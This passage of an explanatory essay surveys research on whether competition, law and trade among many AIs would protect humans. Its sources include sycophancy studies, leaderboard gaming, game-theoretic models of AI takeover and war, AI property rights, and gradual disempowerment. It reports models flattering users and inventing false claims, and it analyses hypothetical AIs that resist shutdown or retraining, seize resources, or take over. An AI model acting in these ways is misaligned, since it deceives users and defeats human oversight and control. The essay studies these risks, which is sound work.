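False claims usually became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Most messages still contained no false claims, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

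The gains also held with human audiences. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, participants preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. But the messages that competed during training came from the same model, so the experiment shows what training for approval can do, which is only part of what a contest between different AIs would involve.

Flattery is another way to win approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An earlier version of the study used 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments,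 flattering answers made people less willing to repair a conflict, but people rated these answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

People may choose flattery even after trying something else. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, all unlabelled. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering AI, and they tended to say it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

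*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found a limit to this demand. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, sometimes after talking to an AI. The ordinary AI already flattered people, giving 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. When the researchers made it more flattering, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Its advice also did less damage than most experts had predicted. On average, talking to the ordinary AI moved people away from their initial leanings, apparently because it still told them things they hadn't considered.

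The two results are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality in conversations about personal problems, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattery with even more flattery, mostly in economic decisions. People may like some flattery but dislike it beyond a certain amount. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more flattery over time, as we might expect if companies have already settled near the amount customers want.

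### Votes and leaderboards

Companies also compete on public leaderboards, and the best known has been Chatbot Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor writes a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model can't win on its reputation.

The voters reward flattery a little. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons they studied and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. Much of this may be harmless, since it is often right to agree. But when users made wrong moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points. In another dataset, which sampled people from five countries to study their differing values, the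 gap was −2.3 points. Which kind of AI wins can therefore depend on whom researchers ask for a judgment and how they ask.

These votes may not be the main reason that models flatter people. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of their training. Just before developers trained them on people's preferences, the models were already at least 92% as flattering on every test as they were just afterwards. The preference training increased flattery in only four of nine comparisons. But developers also choose the examples for the earlier stages, and could choose ones that please customers.

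A company can also improve its rank without improving its model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose to publish only their best result. If chance typically moves a model's score by 10 points up or down, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high. In a separate experiment, training a model largely on data from the site raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but they disclosed this and also tested the advantage of private versions themselves.

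People could ask other AIs to judge the offers for them, but this may make the problem worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### When competition rewards honesty

The reply to these worries is that deceiving people is a poor strategy when a rival can offer them something better. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for AIs that all have the wrong goals.

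In one of their examples, a doctor consults AIs with ties to different drug companies. Suppose there are two AIs. Each values the patient's health, but adds 5 points if the patient takes its own company's drug and subtracts 5 if the patient takes the other's. The right drug gives the patient 10 points of health and the wrong one gives 6. Each company's drug is right for half of the patients.

If the doctor relies on A's AI and it always recommends A's drug, patients get 8 points on average. B's AI gets 3, because its score counts patients' benefit but includes a penalty for the use of A's drug. If B's AI always recommended the right drug, the doctor would switch to B's AI, and both patients and B's AI would get 10. So A's AI can't keep the doctor by giving biased advice, because its rival would gain by being honest.

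This works because the two biases are opposite, so the average of the AIs' goals is exactly the patient's health. The theorem covers any number of AIs. It requires that some weighted mix of their goals comes within a distance ε of the user's own. If the user tests all the AIs and picks the best, then at any Nash equilibrium:

user's result ≥ result with a perfectly aligned AI − 2ε

Collina and colleagues also tested whether such mixes exist by asking 100 versions of a language model to rate films. The best weighted mix of the ratings matched people's average ratings with at least 71% less error than the best single version. A simple average did worse than the best single version, so the weights matter. The researchers had to find good weights for their test, but the user in the theorem only has to choose well among the AIs.

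These conditions are still demanding, because the user has to know how each AI will behave and make the best use of what it says, and each AI has to commit to its behaviour in advance. The studies of flattery suggest that people often can't tell which advice is best, at least when it is about themselves. Competition should work better where people can check the results, such as whether a program runs, than where they have to rely on an AI's promise about what it will do after it has won.

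The theorem also depends on biases that offset each other. If both drug companies profited whenever patients took more pills than they needed, both AIs would be biased toward recommending too many, and neither would gain by recommending fewer. The calculator and the blocker have opposite goals regarding pi, but no mix of their goals places any value on heating the town's homes. Each might warn the town about the other's plans to win its support, but neither has a reason to mention a plan they share, such as taking over the power station once they no longer need the town's permission.

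## Whether law and trade can turn the pursuit of resources to common benefit

Most people want more money, and most of them try to get it by working rather than by robbing their neighbours. If the law protected the town's power station, the calculator might get its extra electricity by designing medicines for the town and spending the proceeds on a solar farm. The blocker might do the same. Both systems would still want the same resources, but the town could end up with better medicine and no less electricity.

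The role of law and trade is probably the strongest objection to the idea that AIs are dangerous because they want the same resources. On this view, AIs with opposed goals will all want energy and money, but they won't get them at outsiders' expense.

### Shared law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares living among very capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and protection from theft, and don't usually check how the locals answer surveys about values. Hanson thinks people could prosper among robots with strange values if the robots respected property rights. This would work best if the robots settled disputes with people under the same law they used among themselves.

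Hanson answers the worry that people will have nothing to sell by saying they could live on savings, as retirees do. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson notes that most horses could no longer earn their keep once cars arrived. Unlike horses, people can own land and shares. Hanson argues that modest savings could support many descendants if property rights are secure.

Secure property doesn't stop richer neighbours from outbidding people, as Hanson acknowledges. If two groups both want houses with sea views, the richer group will get most of them, and the problem gets worse the more alike their tastes are. Instrumental convergence predicts that AIs will all want electricity. Suppose their demand makes it four times as expensive. A town that buys its power on a fixed budget would get a quarter as much, while a town that owns its power station could keep all the power or sell half for twice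 what the whole output used to be worth. So secure property mainly protects people who already own what AIs want.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument about a world of many AIs. One person, company or country rarely holds more than 80% of the wealth or power, and Barnett expects the same of AIs. An AI that tried to take over would have to fight all the others, which would be wasteful and risky, when it could become very rich while obeying the law. It would also have a personal interest in property rights, because newer AIs will eventually make it obsolete, and helping to rob people would weaken the rule that protects its own savings. Barnett compares this to why societies don't seize the wealth of everyone over the age of 80. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett suggests eventually bringing AIs into the legal system, with rights to own themselves and make contracts.

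Barnett adds that AIs would have little reason to attack people too weak to threaten them. This removes fear as a motive, but an AI could still want those people's resources, such as a power station.

### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, turn the argument into a model and a legal proposal. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals are wrong, the developer will want to switch it off or retrain it, and a capable AI will want to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein give the two sides these payoffs:

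| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Promising not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful takeover no court would be left to enforce the promise.

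Courts can enforce small deals, so Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than either could get from a successful attack.

This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only for very patient players. If a payoff in the next round is worth γ times as much as one now, trading forever is worth

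3 ÷ (1 − γ)

which exceeds 5,000 only when γ is above 0.9994. When γ is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000. With one exchange a day, a γ of 0.9994 means valuing next year's payoffs at about 80% of today's. That isn't very demanding, and more frequent exchanges would make it easier. But an AI that expects people to switch it off soon has a reason to be less patient. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, although trade makes both sides richer and so leaves more to steal.

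Even very patient players may fight, because each does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while AIs are too weak to be dangerous. Giving up something valuable when nobody could force them to would be some evidence that people meant to keep the peace.

There is evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less religious conflict today where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the parties were people with broadly similar abilities, so the results are weaker evidence about how a party would act if it could replace its trading partner with a machine.

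### Trading with someone who is worse at everything

An AI can gain by trading with people even if it does every job better than they do. This is because of comparative advantage, which depends on how much of one thing each party gives up to make another. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with a person and an AI that both make hamburgers and cat videos.

| | Energy for one hamburger | Energy for one cat video |
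|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI is 2,000 times as efficient as the person at making hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at making videos. But it gives up four hamburgers for every video it makes, while the person gives up only one. So the person should make a video and trade it for two hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for the energy that would have made one. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make.

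Any price between one and four hamburgers per video would benefit both the person and the AI, but the person may not be able to live on it. Someone who can make one video a day and needs five hamburgers a day to survive would starve even if the AI paid the full four. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee wages above subsistence. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* thinks the principle helps people who work alongside narrow AI, but not people competing with AI that can do whole jobs for less than any human wage.

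The example also assumes that the AI can't take the person's energy. If it can, it has three choices:

| What the AI does | AI's gain | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the person | Nothing | 1 hamburger |
| Trades two hamburgers for a video | 10 joules | 2 hamburgers |
| Takes the person's energy | 10,000 joules, minus the effort of taking it | Nothing |

Taking the energy is better for the AI than trading unless taking it requires more than 9,990 joules of effort. A more capable AI has even more to gain from taking the energy. If the AI became ten times as efficient at both tasks, the trade would still save it half a video's worth of energy, but the person's energy could make 5,000 videos instead of 500.

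Yudkowsky makes the same point about land in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but Native American labor wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with someone to ignoring them, so it doesn't show that trade is better than conquest.

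Salib and Goldstein accept this limit and argue that it depends on which resource the AI is short of. They imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and has more electricity than its chips can use. It would rather use its chips for that than for steering repair robots, so it pays people to maintain its servers. People don't need chips to live, so keeping them alive uses little of what the AI is short of. But if it were short of energy, its best plan would be to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

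They suggest that a more powerful AI might escape an energy shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power. That could help for a time, but chip factories also need land, materials and electricity, so an AI short of chips has a reason to seek these too. The calculator would pay the town's engineers only until it could build robots that did the work with fewer chips, or build so many chips that the number used no longer mattered.

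In the online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends largely on whether people keep an advantage in producing something. If they don't, their safety depends on whether AIs continue to respect what people already own.

### Promises that a stronger party won't keep

Just as a rival that is falling behind may fight now instead of settling, people might attack an AI that they expect to overtake them. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard model from the study of war, in which war is a gamble that destroys part of the prize:

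value of war = chance of winning × (1 − fraction destroyed) × resources

Suppose people and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a war this year would get both years' resources, but the war would destroy a fifth of them. If people have a 70% chance of winning, war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 200 = 112 units to them.

Suppose the AI is improving so fast that people would have only a 10% chance of winning a war next year. War would then be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 units to them, so the AI could offer them 8 and they would have to accept. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units this year, they would get only 108 in total, which is less than they could expect from attacking now.

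Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 60 units each year. People would get 120 instead of 112, and the AI would get 80 instead of the 48 it could expect from war. But the following year, the AI would have no reason to hand over 60 units when 8 would be enough. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one can't credibly promise to keep it.

The problem is easier when power shifts gradually. If people's chance of winning fell only to 50%, the AI would have to leave them 40 units next year. Peace could then be worth up to 140 to them, so they could accept many deals. Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational parties may be able to avoid war when power shifts continuously. But AI systems sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and an AI that improved itself could shift the balance of power very quickly.

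Mutual dependence through trade can also prevent the war in the first example, but only if the AI will still need people after it becomes stronger. Suppose that peaceful trade gives people another 3 units each year. Peace is then worth up to 114, just enough to prevent the war. But if the AI stops needing their work once it gets stronger, people gain the 3 units only this year, for a total of 111, and attacking is better again.

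### Rules that would slow the shift

Laws could try to keep AIs from becoming too strong, and Salib and Goldstein think economic rights would make such laws easier to enforce. An AI that owns nothing and expects to be shut down has little to lose by breaking the law, but one with money and contracts can be fined or lose its licence to trade.

Salib and Goldstein propose forbidding AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from investing in weapons and political influence. AIs might also have to record how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much closer a violation brought the AI to being uncontrollable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. They contrast this with a 2025 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI agents to want to obey the law. The two approaches could work together, since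 penalties would matter most when the training failed.

AIs' freedom to make contracts would also need limits. Trading agents in a simulated auction have already formed cartels at their customers' expense. If AIs could enforce cartel agreements in court, price fixing would become easier, so competition law would have to apply to them too.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. A stronger AI would then have less to gain by breaking its promises. But Goldstein notes that agreements about off-switches and self-improvement are especially hard to make, because the agreements themselves change the balance of power, leaving the side that concedes weaker in every later negotiation.

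None of these rules would stop an AI that was strong enough to ignore the courts. Salib and Goldstein say economic rights would make no difference to an AI like that. Their proposal is for AIs that could do serious damage but would still run a real risk by fighting.

### Laws that AIs need among themselves

If there are many powerful AIs, they may enforce laws against each other even when people are too weak to do it. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace explains that without law, the strongest coalition can rob everyone else. Law commits a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed, so even a strong robber faces a stronger opponent.

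Grace gives two reasons why selfish AIs might keep this commitment. First, a plot to break it is dangerous to organize, because each new recruit might report the others and the majority would punish them. Second, a successful robbery makes another more likely, and the robbers might be the victims next time.

Suppose ten AIs own 9 units of resources each and people own 10. If the AIs rob people and share the proceeds equally, each ends up with 10 units. But if the robbery creates more than a 10% chance that each AI will later lose everything, each AI's expected loss is larger than the 1 unit it gained. Each AI would then be better off leaving people alone, even if it didn't care about them.

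This protection fails if robbing people doesn't make AIs fear for their own property. "Take from humans, but never from AIs" is an easy rule to understand, and AIs could easily stop there. If each AI thought the robbery created only a 2% chance of losing its own 10 units, its expected loss would be 0.2 units, leaving a net gain of 0.8. The AIs would also find it easier to organize, because each could guess which side the others would take.

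People have often secured property rights among themselves while denying them to others. The herders of Törbel excluded foreigners from their pasture, and European states made treaties with each other while dividing up Africa. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent money to the accused lost it and became reluctant to trade with Portugal. Robbing one group therefore harmed others, as Grace's argument predicts, but this didn't protect the victims.

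Grace and Hanson both suggest making the line between people and AIs less obvious. Many kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, and friendships and business partnerships between people and AIs would make it harder to guess who would side with whom. Both also want the same laws to apply to everyone. Grace thinks designing separate laws for people and AIs from the start would be terrible.

Salib and Goldstein propose keeping AIs from growing too strong by denying them some rights that people have, including rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement. Giving AIs these rights could be very dangerous, since software can copy itself in minutes. But withholding them would write the distinction between people and AIs into law, and AIs might later use the same distinction to exclude people. Lawmakers could perhaps avoid some of this risk by limiting actions instead of groups, for example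 by capping the computing power that any owner, human or AI, may control without inspection.

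## What a world shaped by many rivals offers those whose goals none of them holds

Suppose law and trade fail to protect the town, and powerful AIs decide what happens to nearly everything. None of them cares about it. The town might still be better off with many such AIs than with one.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, has yet to see a strong argument that people whose goals no powerful AI system shares would do better under many rival systems than under one, though this is often assumed. The discussion starts from value fragility, the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimizes very hard will be worth little to the other.

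For example, one AI might want the greatest total happiness and another the greatest average happiness. Both would cure a disease that makes everyone miserable. But with enough power, the first might create a trillion people with 1 unit of happiness each, and the second a thousand people with a million units each. The second future is a thousandth as good as the first by total happiness, and the first is a millionth as good as the second by average happiness.

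Multipolar value fragility extends the value fragility claim to a future that many agents, none with exactly your values, optimize at once. One argument for it relies on multipolar–unipolar equivalence, the claim that many such agents together are no better for you than one.

This equivalence could arise in two ways. The agents might merge their goals, as Dai suggested, which would leave one optimizer. Or they might divide the universe, and each might optimize its own part as hard as a single ruler would have. One part would then fill up with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks, which is no better for someone who values none of these things than a universe filled with only one of them.

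Both routes depend on predictions about what the agents would do, and Carlsmith thinks these need evidence of their own. But even if rivals wouldn't merge or divide everything, an outsider might still not do well.

### Three reasons to prefer many

Having more AIs raises the chance that at least one shares your values, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that some would advocate for humanity. But if 20 AIs each get a twentieth of everything, the share you can expect to go towards your values is the same as if one AI took it all. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible therefore has no reason to prefer 20 AIs to one. A town that only wants to live well does have a reason, because it could do so on a tiny part of one AI's twentieth.

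Carlsmith objects that if values are fragile, an AI has to share yours exactly to help you, which is unlikely even with many AIs. An AI with many different values might not help either. If it values a hectare of park at 1 and a hectare of data centre at 3, it may build only data centres, even though it values parks. The argument from numbers therefore works only if roughly similar values are good enough and the friendly AI can keep its share.

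Rivals might also stop each other from pushing any goal to the extreme. If the damage comes from an agent going from 90% of what it could achieve to 99.9999%, rivals that hold it below 90% might prevent it. Carlsmith can't think of a convincing example, and points out that an agent always does the best it can with the options it has. An agent that calculates pi still uses all its electricity on pi when it has half as much. To help the town, the rivals would have to block the specific steps that harm it. They might do so if each of them would take the town's power station last, but taking from the town is usually easier than taking from a rival.

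Limits of this kind should help more when the AIs' goals are nearly right. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of honesty might behave well until it has enough power to find the strange cases where its idea differs from ours. But an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would produce almost nothing people value, even if it pursued that goal weakly.

The last reason is that interaction between rivals can produce things that none of them intended. Nobody designed the English language or the layout of most old cities, and many people value both. Carlsmith considers this idea worth exploring but doesn't see why the result would be better for an outsider. Unintended effects can also do harm. Trees competing for light gave woodpeckers a home, but cyanobacteria probably poisoned many of their neighbours while competing for the same resource. An argument would therefore have to identify something valuable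 that the rivals would produce by accident and keep producing.

One reader answered Carlsmith with the example of a completely selfish person. The rest of humanity has different values and is billions of times more powerful, yet it usually lets this person keep a home and some savings. This shows that an outsider can do well among much stronger parties that don't share its goals. But the reader attributes this to laws, moral norms and respect for other people, so the example supports the case for having many rival AIs only if those AIs would have something similar.

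An AI can also be an outsider, with values nobody else shares. If people stay in control, such an AI may expect little from the future and so have more reason to attack. Having to share the gains with other AIs would weaken that reason. Suppose an AI values controlling the universe at 100 and a future run by people at 3. A takeover with an even chance of success is worth 50 to it if it acts alone, but only 2.5 if it must share the gains equally with 19 others. In the second case, it would do better to leave people in charge.

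### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

In the discussion so far, the outcome has depended on what the rivals want, but Critch (2021) argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* that competition can lead to much the same outcome whoever takes part. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and gives the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

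Critch's main story about AI is the "production web":

1. Companies buy software that does most of their managers' work. Those that don't buy it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies do business faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Together they can supply materials, buildings, electricity and robots without help from anyone else.
3. Software and robots replace nearly all of their workers within a few years.
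4. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they do any harm. Countries that regulate them strictly lose business to countries that don't.
5. By the time people agree that the companies don't serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.
6. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

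Critch then varies the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, but the ending stays the same. In a faster version, three automated organizations cover the Earth with factories. They divide the planet into three sectors to avoid fighting, and people still lose their land.

In these stories, competition keeps pushing the world in the same direction, because a company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. Giving one company's AI better goals may therefore change little. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure and giving all the AIs strong preferences against harming humanity.

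Commenters objected that the stories assume the problem they are meant to explain. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate and trade as fast as possible, but it would then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, presumably including food and oxygen. Its AI could also warn the board about where this was leading.

Critch answered that boards would tell their AIs to stop checking in with them, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board might wish the others would slow down too, but they might fail to agree. Small losses could also accumulate. If each of 1,000 decisions preserves 99.9% of what the owners care about, only about 37% remains. This assumes that nobody repairs the losses, and an AI that mostly shared its owners' goals would have a reason to help repair them.

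A lot depends on how much caring for people slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start with equal wealth and one grows by 10% a year. If the other cares for people and therefore grows by 9.9%, it still has 48% of their combined wealth after a century. If it grows by only 8%, it has 14%. The commenters thought the slowdown would be tiny. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought companies that ignored human values could gain a decisive lead early on.

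### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument of this kind. The argument doesn't assume that any AI seeks power, so it would hold even if instrumental convergence were false.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology can't do unlimited damage to its followers, because it depends on them to spread it.

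Economies, governments and cultures depend on people, but AI could gradually remove that dependence. As companies replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors, people earn less and have less say in what the economy produces. Governments that tax AI companies instead of workers have less reason to listen to citizens, much like governments funded by oil. AI police and soldiers make protest less effective. AIs also produce and spread more of culture, so an ideology that was bad for people could survive without human followers.

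At worst, AIs would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford to live. In a milder version, people would get richer while losing influence over everything else.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can work in either direction, so they may not keep each other in check the way optimists hope rival AIs would. A government can regulate companies, but companies can also use their growing wealth to lobby the government. Using one system to fix another can also move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people have money again, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them.

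Tom Davidson replies in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that if AIs do what their owners want, income that used to go to workers will go to people who own capital, so some people would keep their power. He doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would compete until they all lost control, since truthful AIs could warn them and help them reach an agreement. He guesses that an extreme concentration of power among a few people and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AIs that do what they are told.

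One reader replied online that people can own things in name only. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another reader pointed out that British kings gave up their power after rebellions and a beheading, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

Davidson's reply seems strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little to people who own no shares in AI companies. They would be outsiders whether a few executives or nobody controlled the machines.

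In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, sometimes before the technology they fear has arrived. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through.

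This is a good reason to doubt that either story would unfold as smoothly as described, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to find it harder to resist as governments and companies come to need them less, so timing would matter a lot. A strike by power-station workers can stop a city today, but it would achieve nothing once robots had taken their jobs.

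### Whether good values can compete

People who hold some power might protect themselves by copying whatever their rivals do to gain more. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that an AI with the wrong goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He follows Jessica Taylor's argument that the people could split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so people would keep 99% of the total.

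The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can copy the methods an AI uses to gain resources. If it holds, someone who wants happy people and an AI that wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they use them. Having better values would then be no disadvantage. But this would not help outsiders who start with no resources, since growing at the same rate as everyone else would still leave them with nothing.

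In 2025, Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete even if people learn to give AIs exactly the goals they intend. An agent with good values might refuse to lie or exploit others, have to protect fragile human bodies, or stop to consider whether a plan is right while its rivals carry on.

The hardest case is an agent with what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, which wants only to consume and expand. Suppose that burning most of a galaxy's resources lets an agent reach the next galaxy 1% sooner. Someone who wants to build something there would rather keep the resources, and so would a paperclip maximizer. These two could agree to travel more slowly, which would also solve the problem for many of Hanson's colonists. A locust would refuse because it wants to burn the galaxy, so if all three set out from the same place, it would arrive everywhere first.

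How much the locust gains depends on whether settled galaxies are easy to defend. If they are, which one reader thought about 80% likely, slower agents could keep what they had already reached. Carlsmith also concedes that it is slightly unfair to search all possible values for the ones that would beat ours. Nobody has to build a locust, although competition might gradually favour agents that are more like one.

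A universe of locusts might not be entirely worthless either. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and outwit each other, and perhaps any mind that capable is conscious. But Carlsmith thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that the best futures would probably require limits on locust-like agents. An authority strong enough to enforce those limits everywhere, however, could also become a tyranny or prevent further progress.

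A group of rivals, rather than a single ruler, might enforce the limits. A paperclip maximizer would also lose its galaxies to the locusts, so it has its own reason to help keep them out, but it has no reason to support a limit on paperclips.
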